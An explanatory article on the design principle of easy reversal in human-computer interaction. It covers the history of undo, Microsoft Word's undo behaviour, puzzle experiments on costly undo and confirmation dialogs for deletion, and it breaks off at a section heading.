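# Easy reversal in human-computer interaction design and its lessons for AI agents

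## The principle of easy reversal and its terms

Easy reversal is a principle of human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers and how to design systems for them. Under this principle, people should be able to undo what they do on a computer with little effort. Its best-known statement is due to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who drew up a list of "golden rules" of interface design in 1985 and has revised it in successive editions of his textbook. In *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues (2016) word the sixth rule as "Permit easy reversal of actions" and explain that reversal relieves anxiety, because people know they can undo their errors, and encourages them to explore unfamiliar options.

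The rule does not specify how much a single reversal should cover. It may be one action, one data-entry task or a complete group of actions, such as the entry of a name and address. The choice matters because someone who has typed a full address into the wrong customer's record would rather undo it in one step than in many.

The rule also has a limit, since actions should be reversible only "as much as possible". Deletion is the usual hard case, which makes it a good test of the principle. The first rule on the same list is consistency, but Shneiderman and colleagues permit exceptions that are few and easy to understand, such as requiring confirmation of a delete command. Suppose a woman has two files in a folder, "report" and "report-old". She means to delete the old one but deletes the current one.

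### Direct manipulation

Shneiderman's rule belongs with a style of interface he calls direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects instead of typing commands. His *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* sets out three requirements. The objects and actions of interest stay visible. Physical actions or presses of labelled buttons replace complex syntax. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and users see their effect on the object at once.

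Dragging a file from one folder to another meets all three. If the file lands in the wrong folder, the woman sees it there and drags it back. She needs no undo command (a command that restores the state before an earlier action), because the ordinary opposite action has the same effect. Shneiderman makes this point when he writes that users whose actions turn out to be counterproductive "can simply change the direction of their activity". *Reflections on Undo*, a report on how undo commands should behave, also treats the ability to undo with ease, "not necessarily with an undo command", as a key feature of direct manipulation.

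However, a person can reverse an action by performing its opposite only if she notices the result, remembers where the file came from, and has an interface that offers an opposite. Many commands have none. *Concepts and Implications of Interactive Recovery* (Gordon, Leeman and Lewis, 1984) gives an example from text editing. A command that changes every "a" to "b" turns both "abcd" and "bacd" into "bbcd", so nobody can work out the original text from only the result and the command's name. An undo command therefore needs information that the system saved when the original command ran. A deletion that saves nothing is the extreme case, because the result is the same whatever the file contained.

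### Early undo commands and the case for them

Undo commands are older than Shneiderman's rule. In his *Hypertext '87 Keynote Address*, van Dam said that, to the best of his knowledge, the first system to have one was FRESS, a text-editing and hypertext system that he and his students at Brown University began to design in 1968. FRESS saved every edit in a shadow version of its data, and undo became its most popular feature, although van Dam thought a single level of undo "wholly inadequate for serious work". *Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) described the Programmer's Assistant, part of a system for programming in LISP. It kept a history list of what the programmer had typed, with enough information to reverse the side effects. At IBM, Miller and Thomas (1976), in *Behavioral Issues in the Use of Interactive Systems*, considered people who were not computer professionals and proposed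 an "undo" command that would take back at least the last command. They saw that the system would then have to store every file that the command had modified. By 1984, Gordon and colleagues could list several experimental editors with undo, and commercial products, such as Apple's Lisa computer, with limited forms of it.

Both of Shneiderman's reasons appear in this early work. Miller and Thomas considered a user who accidentally deletes all of his personal files. The standard remedy was a backup copy, which restored the files as they had been some days before. They argued that an undo command would do better, and that merely knowing of it could ease the acute distress of new users who worry about "doing something wrong". The designers of Etude, a text editor begun in 1979, had a similar worry. According to *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, people who fear an unrecoverable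 error become timid and overly cautious, and an undo key was the most notable of Etude's remedies.

Teitelman was more interested in how undo helps programmers experiment. In his example, a programmer removes a property from every member of a list called ELTS, then realizes he meant the list called ELEMENTS. Without undo, he must either reconstruct the lost information or return to his last backup and repeat the work he has done since. He could have saved his work beforehand, but saving was slow and took a lot of computing resources, and people do not take precautions before an operation that looks harmless. With the Programmer's Assistant, he types UNDO and runs the command again on the right list. Teitelman concluded that programmers could now try out changes without thinking through every consequence first.

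Teitelman also raised the objection that the command would promote sloppy working habits. He replied that critics had made the same complaint about interactive computing in general, and that programmers who need not anticipate every consequence usually pay more attention to the conceptual difficulties of their problem. That may be right, but he reported only how often people used the assistant's features and offered no comparison with programmers who lacked the command. Shneiderman and colleagues describe the golden rules as derived from experience and in need of validation in each domain. Both reasons for easy reversal began as the judgment of experienced designers, and whether people behave as those designers expected is an empirical question.

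### Slips, mistakes and two kinds of recovery

Whether a person can reverse an error depends partly on the kind of error. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an error in which a person does something unintended. In a mistake, the intention itself is wrong. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* makes the same distinction, defining a slip as a departure from the current intention and a mistake as a departure from an appropriate route towards a goal.

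MIT's *Reading 4* (2017), course notes on interface safety, also explains what causes slips and mistakes. Slips happen while people carry out procedures they have already learned, generally because their attention is elsewhere, and the wrong action tends to be very similar to the right one or much more frequent. Mistakes happen in planning and reasoning. The notes count memory failures separately, as lapses, but group them with slips. They put the chance of an error in any one step of a learned procedure at typically 1 to 5%, depending on context, and the chance in a step of problem-solving much higher. Slips are still more common overall, because people spend most of their time on things they know how to do.

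The woman who clicked on "report" when she was aiming for "report-old" made a slip, which tends to happen when two similar names are side by side. She would have made a mistake if she had deleted "report-old" deliberately, believing that the newer file had replaced it, when it held the only copy of an appendix she needed. The two errors differ most in when she is likely to find out. She may notice the slip by glancing at the folder, because the wrong file is missing. After the mistake, the folder looks exactly as she wanted, so she may learn of the loss only when somebody asks for the appendix a month later.

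Once she has noticed, she can recover in two ways, which the textbook *Human-Computer Interaction*, by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, calls backward and forward recovery. Backward recovery undoes the effects of an action and returns to an earlier state. Forward recovery accepts the present state and works from there towards the desired one. The book's example of forward recovery is a house of cards, where if you sneeze while placing a card on the seventh level, you can only rebuild. For the lost report, backward recovery means getting the file back as it was, and forward recovery means rewriting it from notes or asking a colleague who once received a copy. Restoring last week's backup combines the two, because she gets back an older version of the file and has to redo the work she did after that.

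Dix and colleagues derive from this the principle of commensurate effort, which holds that the harder an action is to undo, the harder it should be to do. If an operating system makes it hard to recover deleted files, deleting a file should take more effort than renaming one.

Designers decide how little effort counts as "easy." The textbook by Dix and colleagues gives the example of a video recorder that its owner has programmed wrongly. The designers measure ease by the number of explicit actions needed to restore the earlier settings. The least they will accept is an undo that takes as many actions as the faulty programming did, and they aim for two at most. Dix and colleagues then question their own example. Fewer actions may not make an undo easier to use, and perhaps the designers should have asked why people program the recorder wrongly, in which case undo might not be necessary. Designers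 still need both reversal and prevention, and have to divide their effort between them.

### Four devices against a wrong deletion

Designers have four common devices for protecting a user's files. Undo reverses an action after it has run. Soft deletion hides or moves an item but keeps it recoverable for a time, as a trash bin does. A confirmation dialog requires the user to answer a question, such as "Are you sure?", before an action runs. Delayed execution holds an action for a set period, during which the user can cancel it.

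| Device | When it acts | What it costs the user | Which wrong deletions it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | After the deletion, when the person gives the command | Nothing until there is an error, then usually a single command | Slips, and those mistakes that she notices while the system still holds the earlier state |
| Soft deletion | From the deletion until the bin is emptied | A search through the bin after an error; deleted files also go on taking up space | Slips and mistakes alike, if she notices before the bin is emptied |
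| Confirmation dialog | Before the deletion | An extra response to every deletion, correct or not | Slips, if she reads the question; few mistakes, since she still wants the deletion |
| Delayed execution | Between the command and its effect | A wait before every deletion takes effect | Whatever she notices before the delay runs out, which will mostly be slips |

Of the four devices, only the confirmation dialog demands a response to every deletion. MIT's notes give two objections to it. It doubles the button presses for a frequent command. More seriously, expert users learn "Delete, then OK" as a single procedure and stop reading the dialog, which then slows them down without preventing errors. Norman has also criticised such dialogs because people confirm the deletion without checking which file they chose. The notes conclude that reversibility is generally far better than confirmation,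 though operations that are very hard to reverse may deserve a dialog. Some of these operations can be made easier to reverse. For example, a program that saves drafts automatically doesn't need to ask for confirmation when someone quits with unsaved work.

Undo and soft deletion work equally well when a user deletes a file by accident and notices at once, but they differ if she has kept working. An undo command that reverses her actions in order will remove her later edits, perhaps an hour of good work, before it restores the file, whereas the bin restores the file and leaves everything else unchanged. Teitelman's assistant avoided this problem by letting the programmer undo a single event and keep later ones, though formal models of undo disagree about what should happen in such cases.

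A system can also combine these devices. The Programmer's Assistant had a component called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which corrected spelling and typing errors. If a correction would change the user's own program, DWIM displayed the proposed change and waited for approval. If the user did not answer within a time limit they had set, DWIM made the change and carried on. Treating silence as consent is risky for most actions, but it was tolerable here because the user could undo every DWIM correction.

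The DWIM question is a distant forerunner of the permission prompts that many people now answer every day. A permission prompt is a confirmation dialog in which a person allows or refuses an action that an AI agent has proposed, such as a command that would delete "report". An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. Writing around 1997 about a much simpler generation of software agents, Shneiderman argued that users become anxious when a system makes surprising changes, because they may be unable to predict the next change or restore the previous state. He thought that consulting users before each change would help, but that the interruptions might still annoy them and break their concentration.

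## Undo in Microsoft Word and the risk of relying on it

*User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (Archer, Conway and Schneider, 1984) proposed an influential description of the record that an undo command needs. Its script model consists of three lists. The user history contains everything the user has done, including every undo. The active script contains only the commands that produce the current document. The pending script contains the commands that the user has undone but can still restore with redo.

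*Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, gives an example in which a user types "hi" into a text editor, types "everybody", and then uses the commands undo and redo.

| Command | User history | Active script | Pending script | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "hi" | type "hi" | type "hi" | empty | hi |
| Type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |
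| Undo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo | type "hi" | type "everybody" | hi |
| Redo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo, redo | type "hi", type "everybody" | empty | hi everybody |

The document is the same after the fourth command as after the second, although the user history is twice as long. Only the active script determines the text, so running its commands in order on an empty page would produce the same document. The model describes only how undo behaves, so a program need not store the lists in this form.

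Suppose the user types "all" after the undo instead of redoing. Word 6, like most later programs with several levels of undo, adds the new command to the active script and empties the pending script. The document now reads "hi all", and redo cannot bring back "everybody". Discarding the old commands makes sense because the meaning of a command often depends on the ones before it. For instance, a pending command to bold the second word would now apply to a different word.

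A better design could only partly avoid such losses and still behave as people expect, because Gordon and colleagues proved that two reasonable expectations of undo contradict each other. People expect undoing a command to leave the program exactly as if they had never given it, and they expect redo to reverse an undo. Suppose someone types "cat" and undoes it, types "dog" and undoes it, and then gives the redo command. If redo reverses the latest undo, she gets "dog". But if undoing "dog" left the program as though she had never typed it, the latest undo is the one that removed "cat", and redo should bring back "cat". Word 6 brings back "dog", because typing "dog" had already emptied the pending script, the list of commands waiting for redo. Its undo restores the earlier document but not the earlier list.

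### One step of undo in Word 5.1

Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, compared two generations of Microsoft Word to show that undo can sometimes increase the risks it is meant to reduce. They took Word 5.1 as a good example of the older generation, which could undo only one step. A second undo reversed the first, so the command switched between two versions of the document. Each new edit made the previous one permanent.

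The undo command in Word 5.1 skipped "passive" actions such as scrolling and reversed the last "active" one, meaning the last action that changed the document. *Dealing with Undo* (Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, 1997) gives the example of someone who types a word, moves the scrollbar and then chooses undo. She would consider scrolling her last action, but Word would undo the typing.

Word's designers also had to decide how much typing counted as one action. Earlier versions treated each character separately, which was disastrous when someone typed over a selected passage by accident. If a user selected a page and typed "The" before looking up, undo could remove only the "e", and the page was lost. Word 5.1 grouped short runs of uninterrupted typing into a single step, and did the same with most interactions in a dialog box. According to Dix and colleagues, this came much closer to what people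 think of as the last thing they did.

Changes of view caused more trouble. Word 5.1 let users edit a document in normal, page layout and outline modes, and it also had a print preview. A user who accidentally deleted a passage in normal mode could still undo the deletion after switching to page layout, but if she switched to outline mode, the undo command was greyed out. Neither switch altered the document, so she had no reason to expect a difference. Print preview also blocked undo, but this troubled Dix and colleagues less because entering it felt like a major transition. They mention similar oddities with styles and hidden text.

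Such gaps are easy to leave in a program. A programmer and designer explained in Salon (2000) that a general undo must remember every change to the user's data, and that few application frameworks provided one, so each team had to write its own. The writer thought Word's undo was pretty good overall, but complained that it "frequently behaves in an unpredictable manner".

### A hundred steps in Word 6

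Word 6 corrected the fault with outline mode and allowed up to 100 steps of undo. Dix and colleagues suspected that the two changes were connected, since a long history would be much less useful if changing the view cut it off. Word 6 kept a history list and a redo list, which correspond to the active and pending scripts. The user could step back one command at a time or choose how far back to go from a scrolling menu. She could also scroll through the document between undos to check whether she had reached the version she wanted, since it is hard to remember which of 100 commands led to it.

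Relying on undo in Word was risky because any new edit emptied the redo list. Dix and colleagues describe someone who has been working on a new document for some time and notices an error. She opens the undo menu, scrolls too far and releases the mouse, and Word takes her back to a blank page. Redo would restore her work, but as she reaches for the button she touches the space bar. Word treats the space as a new edit and discards the redo list. Undo can remove the space, but that only returns her to the blank page.

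Dix and colleagues call this the irrevocable loss of up to the last 100 commands, and conclude that more steps of undo mean more risk. This overstates the loss, because a saved copy of the file would survive and only work since the last save would be lost for good. The accident also takes two slips in a row. If the slips were independent and each happened at the 1 to 5% rate in MIT's notes, the accident would happen in between one in 10,000 and one in 400 long undos.

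A deliberate edit can do the same damage, though. A writer might undo 60 steps to reread a paragraph she has since cut, correct a spelling error there out of habit, and find that she cannot return to the latest version. She meant to make the correction but misunderstood how Word works, so more care with the keyboard would not have prevented the loss. Word 6 removed the rule that each edit made the previous one permanent, but the next edit after an undo now made the undo permanent, and few users would expect typing one character to discard the 60 commands they had undone.

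### Whether users can predict undo

In *State, Display and Undo*, a 1992 technical report from the University of York, Wright, Monk and Harrison tested how well people understood Word's undo. Experienced users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some contexts. They found it hard to predict how Word would group their actions into steps, although the grouping seems right in most circumstances. They still considered undo useful. Dix and colleagues, who summarise the study in *Alas I am Undone*, suggest that this was partly because undo often "does it right". Their summary doesn't give the number of participants or how often they were wrong, so it is evidence that wrong predictions occur but not that they are common.

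Other experiments suggest that better grouping would solve only part of the problem. *Investigating the Granularity of the Undo Function in Human-Computer Interfaces* (1994) reports three experiments on how large a step people expect undo to reverse, using a word-processing task and graphics tasks. People differed greatly in their undo strategies, so no single grouping is likely to match everyone's expectations. They agreed more about which actions undo should cover, and expected it to work for almost every kind. A user who expects this would be surprised to find the command greyed out in outline mode, and would have had no reason to be careful beforehand.

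### The argument that undo invites risk

Dix and colleagues start from Shneiderman's point that easy reversal encourages people to explore. Exploring means trying actions that may turn out badly, so people who explore more will need undo more often. If undo works almost every time, they come to depend on it. When it fails, they may lose something they would have kept if they had been more careful.

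Dix and colleagues conclude only that some errors will occur with undo that would not have occurred without it. They do not claim that people would be better off without undo, and they allow that undo that works 99% of the time may be no worse overall than none. Their conclusion follows if undo sometimes fails and if people take more risks when they have it. Word provides examples of failure, but they offer no data on the extra risk-taking, and the 99% figure is hypothetical. Their paper argues from examples and measures nothing, though psychologists have since tested a related idea by giving people puzzles in which undoing a move took more effort.

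Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how much the argument can support. Suppose that a writer without undo makes 100 errors a year, all equally costly and all permanent. With undo she becomes less careful and makes *m* times as many, and undo repairs each with probability *p*. Her permanent losses are then 100 × *m* × (1 − *p*), which is more than 100 only if

*m* > 1/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.99, undo would leave her worse off only if she made more than a hundred times as many errors, or 10,000 a year. The threshold falls to ten times as many at *p* = 0.9 and twice as many at *p* = 0.5.

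Without undo, a Word user might make 100 errors, all of them permanent. If undo triples her errors to 300 but repairs 99% of them, she can expect three permanent losses, two of them from the 200 extra errors. Most of her remaining losses would then not have happened without undo, even though it cut the total from 100 to three. Someone who looks only at those three losses could easily conclude that undo is harmful.

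The threshold falls if *p* is lower than it seems. Thimbleby (1991) pointed out that undo is useful only if the user knows she has made a mistake and the mistake can be undone, and gave a Macintosh example in which a correctly implemented undo fails the first condition. If the writer notices 95% of her errors in time and undo repairs 99% of those, *p* is about 0.94, and making 17 times as many errors would leave her worse off.

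The increase in errors that would cancel the benefit of undo falls again if undo replaces other precautions. Suppose that without undo she would have kept backup copies, which would have rescued nine errors in ten, and that she stops making them once she has undo. Without undo she would then have had only ten permanent losses a year instead of 100, so with *p* at 0.99 a tenfold increase in errors cancels the benefit.

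The size of the errors matters most. Suppose 99 of her 100 errors a year set her back one minute each, and the remaining one, the loss of a long draft, sets her back 1,000 minutes. Without undo, she loses 1,099 minutes a year. If undo repairs all the small errors but fails on the large one, it works 99 times in 100 but saves her only 99 minutes, or 9% of the total. If all her errors then became 10% more frequent, her expected loss would be 1,100 minutes, slightly more than she lost without undo. The same formula applies if *p* stands for the share of lost time that undo recovers, here 0.09, instead of the share of errors it repairs.

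This last result assumes that large errors increase along with small ones. If undo only makes the writer freer with fonts and phrasing, it repairs every additional error and she still gains. So the argument depends on whether people also become careless with operations that can destroy a great deal of work, and whether undo tends to fail on them. Word 5.1's trouble with outline mode had no obvious connection to the size of the error, but Word 6's trouble with the redo list was connected to it, because it did the most harm after a long undo, when the list held the most work.

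### Confirming, branching and selective undo

Dix and colleagues proposed that Word should ask for confirmation before a large undo becomes permanent. Word could show a dialog after a "big" undo, or provide a separate button for the user to press once she has found the version she wants. The button would be placed where she is unlikely to press it by accident. Dix and colleagues did not specify how many steps count as big.

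The proposal fits the principle of commensurate effort in the textbook by Dix and colleagues. Word 6 violated this principle by letting a single press of the space bar discard 100 commands. The dialog would also burden people less than one on every deletion, because large undos are rare and people would have little chance to start answering it by reflex.

A dialog that appears immediately after an undo asks the user to decide before she has looked at the restored document. Word could instead wait until the first new edit, which would otherwise clear the redo list. The dialog would then protect the list from a stray space, as long as pressing the space bar again did not also answer it.

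A program could avoid the question by keeping the commands that Word 6 threw away. In a branching history, typing "all" after undoing "everybody" starts a second branch, and both "hi everybody" and "hi all" remain available. Gordon and colleagues describe such a history as a tree, in which every state of the document has one predecessor. Going back is therefore unambiguous, but going forward can be ambiguous because several branches may lead out of the same state. They showed that a user who wants to reach a particular branch with one command must specify the branch.

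*A Selective Undo Mechanism for Graphical User Interfaces Based on Command Objects* (Berlage, 1994) describes a system that, according to Dix and colleagues, directly supports a branched history. With such a system, the woman with the blank page could recover her lost document, because it would still exist on the other branch. Dix and colleagues say Word 6 lacked a branched history because of the cost of programming it and the difficulty of showing users the branches in a way they could follow.

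The text editor GNU Emacs keeps everything without displaying a tree. It records each undo as another action, which the user can undo in turn. In *Reflections on Undo*, Mancini, Dix and Levialdi compare this to a video recorder that keeps recording while it rewinds. After typing the stray space, an Emacs user could undo the space and then the earlier undos until her text returned. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi also write that no amount of experimentation seems to reveal the rule. Emacs protects the work, but someone who has just lost a document may not realize that she can get it back.

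Berlage's paper also describes selective undo, which reverses one command and leaves the later ones in place, as Teitelman's assistant could. With it, users would need fewer long undos and so would lose a redo list less often, although it could not recover a list already lost. Selective undo is particularly useful when several people edit one document, because the latest change may be someone else's. Neither selective undo nor branching would have helped with Word 5.1's greyed-out command, which needed a consistent rule about changes of view.

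Selective undo is also difficult because later commands can depend on earlier ones. If a writer inserts a sentence, puts its last word in bold and then undoes only the insertion, the bold command has nothing left to act on. The program has to change or drop that command in a way that the user expects.

*An empirical evaluation of undo mechanisms* compares ordinary linear undo with two forms of selective undo, a "script" form that ignores dependencies between actions and a "cascading" form that takes them into account. People who had to undo something without guidance tended towards the cascading form, and they preferred its handling of dependencies to that of the other two. The experiment covered a single application, so the preference may not hold for word processors. The result suggests that people think of undo in terms of which parts of their work belong together, which often differs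 from the order in which they did them.

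## Puzzle experiments that made undo costly

Dix and colleagues argued, without measurements, that undo invites risk. Psychologists who study problem solving have measured something close to this by giving people puzzles on a computer, making some actions slower or more laborious, and recording how many moves people needed and how long they paused between them. *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999) reported three such experiments, one of which made only the undo command slower or more laborious.

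O'Hara and Payne predicted that people would plan more and act less when moves took more time or effort. They based this on rational analysis, which explains behaviour as a sensible adaptation to the costs and benefits of a situation. A person who wonders whether a move is good can either imagine its consequences, which takes mental effort, or make the move and look, which takes time.

### The slide-jump puzzle

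The classic slide-jump puzzle has a row of squares with counters of one colour on the left, counters of another colour on the right, and an empty square between them. The player has to make the two colours change places. The left-hand counters move only to the right, and the right-hand ones only to the left. A counter can slide into the empty square from the next square or jump into it over one counter of the other colour. Since counters can't move backwards, a player who gets stuck has to undo or start again.

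Suppose each side has two counters. After two moves the player reaches the position in the first row below, where she can slide either the last B or the A beside the gap. The dot marks the empty square.

| Moves made | If she slides the last B | If she slides the A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A B A · B | A B A · B |
| 3 | A B A B · | A B · A B |
| 4 | A B · B A | · B A A B |
| 5 | · B A B A | B · A A B |

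On the left, she needs only three more moves to finish. On the right, no counter can move. Jumping with the B on the fourth move instead would still have left her stuck after the fifth, so sliding the A looks harmless until two moves later.

Every solution of this small version takes exactly eight moves if the player takes none back. Each of the four counters has to travel three squares, or 12 in all. The colours can pass each other only by jumping, which takes four jumps and covers eight squares, and four slides cover the rest. Any extra moves are ones the player made and then took back, so their number shows how much she relied on trial and error.

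Some invented numbers show why the price of undo should matter. Suppose a move takes one second and the player has no idea which counter to slide. If she just tries one, half the time she will make three useless moves and have to undo them. When an undo also takes one second, she wastes ½ × (3 + 3) = 3 seconds on average. When it takes five seconds, she wastes ½ × (3 + 15) = 9 seconds. If she needs five seconds to work out the consequences in her head, she does better to guess with the fast undo and to think with the slow one. In general, thinking for *t* seconds pays if

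*t* < *q* × *k* × (*a* + *u*),

where *q* is the chance that a guess is wrong, *k* is the number of moves she makes before she notices, and *a* and *u* are the times for a move and an undo.

As O'Hara and Payne had predicted, people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves when undo took longer. This is the clearest test of undo among the three experiments, because ordinary moves were as quick as before and players could avoid the delay entirely by making no wrong moves.

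### When every move costs more

In the eight-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they match a given arrangement. She needs no undo command because she can slide a tile back. In *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, Chambers (2006) explains how researchers can find these reversals in the list of tiles moved. In the sequence 7, 8, 3, 3, 8, 6, 3, 2, for example, the run 8, 3, 3, 8 cancels itself out, so only the other four moves affect the final arrangement.

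O'Hara and Payne locked the interface for a time after every move in the eight-puzzle, and people again planned more and needed fewer moves. They got the same result with a lockout in an office administration task, so the effect is not limited to puzzles. But both experiments are weaker evidence about undo than the slide-jump puzzle experiment. The delay followed good moves as well as bad ones, and people may have planned more because they had little to do during it except look at the screen and think.

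In a 1998 paper, O'Hara and Payne compared people who made each move in the eight-puzzle by pressing a single key with people who had to type a string of characters. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006) report in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* that the people who typed paused longer between moves, needed fewer of them, and talked more about their plans when asked to think aloud. Chambers adds that they kept their advantage after switching to the single-key interface. They had apparently learned a better way to solve the puzzle, unlike people who had used the single key throughout.

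Waldron and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 72 students at Cardiff University, who rearranged ten coloured blocks in a four-by-four grid to match a target. Half moved blocks with arrow keys, and the other half typed a command for each move, which took about 2.5 seconds longer. Students using arrow keys averaged 44.6 moves per problem, and those who typed averaged 35.8. The students who typed were also less likely to declare a pattern finished when it did not match the target. Their planning saved moves, but they took longer over each problem.

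A delay in seeing the target can also make planning harder. In the same experiment, students who had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds to see the target looked at it less often, relied on memory and needed 42.4 moves per problem, compared with 38.0 for students who could always see it. *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011) found that such a delay led people to plan more before they acted, but *Paying the price works*, by Morgan and Patrick, reports that it did not reduce the number of moves. Morgan and Patrick did find that the same delay reduced moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, perhaps because the target there is easier to remember.

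### The RAND lockout study

RAND, an American research institute, had already tried much longer delays. *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology* (Boehm, 1970) describes an experiment in which twenty people, mainly graduate students, had two hours to place three emergency hospitals on a map and write rules for when ambulances should use the freeways. They tried to minimize the average response time while keeping every response within 12 minutes. They could submit a trial solution to the computer at any point, and it returned the average and longest response times.

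The researchers divided the participants into five groups with similar levels of experience. One group had free access to the computer. Two groups had to wait after every trial, one for five minutes and the other for eight. A fourth group's wait varied around an average of five minutes. The fifth group could use the computer freely but was told to use it as little as possible.

In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (1971), Seven, Boehm and Watson report that the group with a five-minute wait found better solutions than either the free-access group or the group with an eight-minute wait, and spent less of their own time. People with free access used about twice as much computer time as those with restrictions. The group that held back voluntarily ran half as many trials as the free-access group and did almost as well. The researchers describe the eight-minute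 wait as disruptive, especially for experienced users, and report that some people with immediate access felt pressure to submit their next trial too early.

Each group had about four people, so one able participant could change its average considerably. Experience affected scores more clearly than the lockout did, and Boehm himself called the study small and exploratory, hardly a predictor for any practical situation. The study also concerns trials in general rather than undo, since a poor choice of hospital sites left nothing to repair and people could simply enter another. Its most useful result for designers may be that people disliked the restrictions even in the groups that did well. If that holds elsewhere, designers who rely on what users say they like may give them more freedom to try things than is good for their results.

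### Requiring people to plan

Delays may work by making people plan, but requiring a plan did not help in an eight-puzzle experiment at Cardiff. Chambers had people enter three moves at a time. They did no better than people who entered single moves, and may have done worse.

In later experiments, Chambers used a scoreboard that rewarded people for planning further ahead but let them decide how far. They solved the problems in fewer moves than a comparison group and took about as long overall. They came to plan about 11 moves at a time when they solved the same eight-puzzle repeatedly, but only about four when the starting position changed each time.

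Making players commit to a fixed number of moves probably fails because how far ahead they need to look changes from one position to the next. In the slide-jump example, a player needs to look only one move ahead to avoid a dead end on her second move, but three moves ahead on her third. Chambers also cites research showing that people usually plan opportunistically, revising a partial plan as they see what happens. A player who must commit to three moves has to guess at positions she would otherwise have seen. With a costly undo, she can save hard thinking for the positions where she expects trouble.

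### Carelessness or harmless trial

These findings fit two accounts of how easy undo affects people. It may make them careless, so they choose badly and get worse results. Or they may replace thought with trial because trying is quicker and does no harm. Both accounts predict more moves when undo is easy, so counting moves can't distinguish them. The quality of people's final results and the time they spend on them are better evidence.

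The best evidence that trial and error can be harmless comes from *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*. It reports an experiment in which people connected cities on a map using a limited length of road, either with or without the option to undo their choices. With undo, they planned less thoroughly at first but improved their routes by reversing decisions, and they finished with better results. The reversals mostly corrected errors, and were more precise when the errors were larger.

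*Undoing in human planning* found that people using undo in a similar map task tended to pause for a long time before a run of undos. This suggests that they still thought about their routes, but did some of the thinking after trying one. The paper concludes that people used undo to explore alternatives as well as to correct errors, and that undo helped them see a path played out in full before judging it.

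The RAND study suggests the opposite. People with free access made more trials than the five-minute group but reached worse solutions, and they did not save any of their own time. In *Just Undo It* (2024), a study of undo in virtual reality, participants said they were "not afraid to make mistakes" and willing to "take risks". They felt more successful with undo, though they did not necessarily perform better. This evidence is closer to what Dix and colleagues had in mind, but it is only self-reported.

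The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Trial and error works well when people can see at once how good a result is and what to change, as on the road map, where they can see which cities their route has missed. Chambers reviews a similar pattern in the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move coloured discs between pegs. In one study, younger adults planned 6.0 moves ahead on average and older adults 4.2, yet the two groups needed similar numbers of moves on most problems. The older adults could apparently make up for weaker plans by looking at the discs as they went along.

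Planning matters more when the immediate result is misleading. Beginners at the eight-puzzle tend to put a tile in its final place whenever they can. This works for one or two tiles, which they then have to move again to place the others. In the hospital task, a slightly better response time can encourage someone to keep adjusting a poor arrangement when she should have started with a different one.

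None of these tasks involves a permanent loss. A player who reaches a dead end loses only seconds, so it can be sensible to think less and try more. The experiments show that the time and effort an action takes changes how much people plan, but they can't show whether people used to easy undo also become careless with actions that destroy their work.

Rational analysis suggests that they need not. If a wrong choice would lose an hour's work, five seconds of thought are worthwhile even when the chance of being wrong is one in 720. But people will make that calculation only if they know what is at stake. A writer in Word 6 who had just undone 60 steps would have had good reason to stop before typing a character if she had known that typing would empty the redo list.

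## Deleting files and sending alerts: confirmation compared with reversal

The players in the puzzle experiments could always start again, but someone who deletes the wrong file may not get it back. Designers have often tried to prevent such mistakes by asking users to confirm the deletion. In his 1983 paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman argued that designers who understand how slips arise can prevent some of them and limit the harm from the rest. His best-known example of a failed safeguard is a dialogue in which the computer asks for confirmation twice and the user still loses his file.

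### Confirming the wrong file

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman imagines a person who tells a computer to delete "my most important file". The computer repeats the name and asks whether he wants to delete the file, and he says yes. It asks whether he is certain, and he says yes more firmly. When it reports that the file has been deleted, he realizes his mistake.

The user makes his error in the first line, when he names the wrong file. The computer's first question repeats the name, so he could notice the mistake there. He doesn't because, as Norman explains, people who have just requested an operation are usually certain that they want it, and they pay more attention to the action than to the object. He takes the question to be about deleting, and he does want to delete something. The second question is worse because it leaves out the name and asks only how certain he is, and he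 would answer a third the same way.

*Programmer's Bookshelf*, a 1991 column in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, quoted an earlier version of this dialogue when it asked whether the success of the mouse had solved any fundamental problem of interface design. The mouse had not solved this one, because someone who clicks on the wrong icon and then on "OK" goes through the same steps as Norman's user and is just as certain.

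A confirmation question can still catch a slip if the person did not expect to see it. Norman describes trying to type "We" but pressing Command instead of Shift, and Command-W is the shortcut for closing the window. A dialog appears where he expected a capital letter, so he reads it, notices the mistake and cancels.

In Norman's second example, he is looking over a file of temporary notes and decides to close it without saving. Another window is active, so the command applies to that one. He expects a dialog, so he accepts it without reading it and loses the text he had typed in the other window. Norman counts this as both a slip and a mistake, because he forgot which window was active and then decided not to read the question.

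Like Norman in the second example, the man in the dialogue had asked for a deletion, so a question about it did not surprise him.

Mistakes get past a confirmation dialog even when people read it carefully. The woman who deletes "report-old", unaware that it holds the only copy of an appendix, can check that the dialog names the file she meant and answer yes. Her false belief is about the file's contents, which the dialog doesn't show. She may even feel surer, because, as Norman observes, carefully monitoring actions that fit a wrong goal can increase confidence in that goal.

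AskTog, a website on interaction design, analysed how the cartoonist Scott Adams accidentally deleted 500 published comments from his blog. The software had only one database, but he thought it held comments in a temporary database until he published them to a second, public one. Asking "Are you sure you want to delete these comments?" would not have helped, because he was sure. He needed to know that the comments would also disappear from the public page.

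### Better questions

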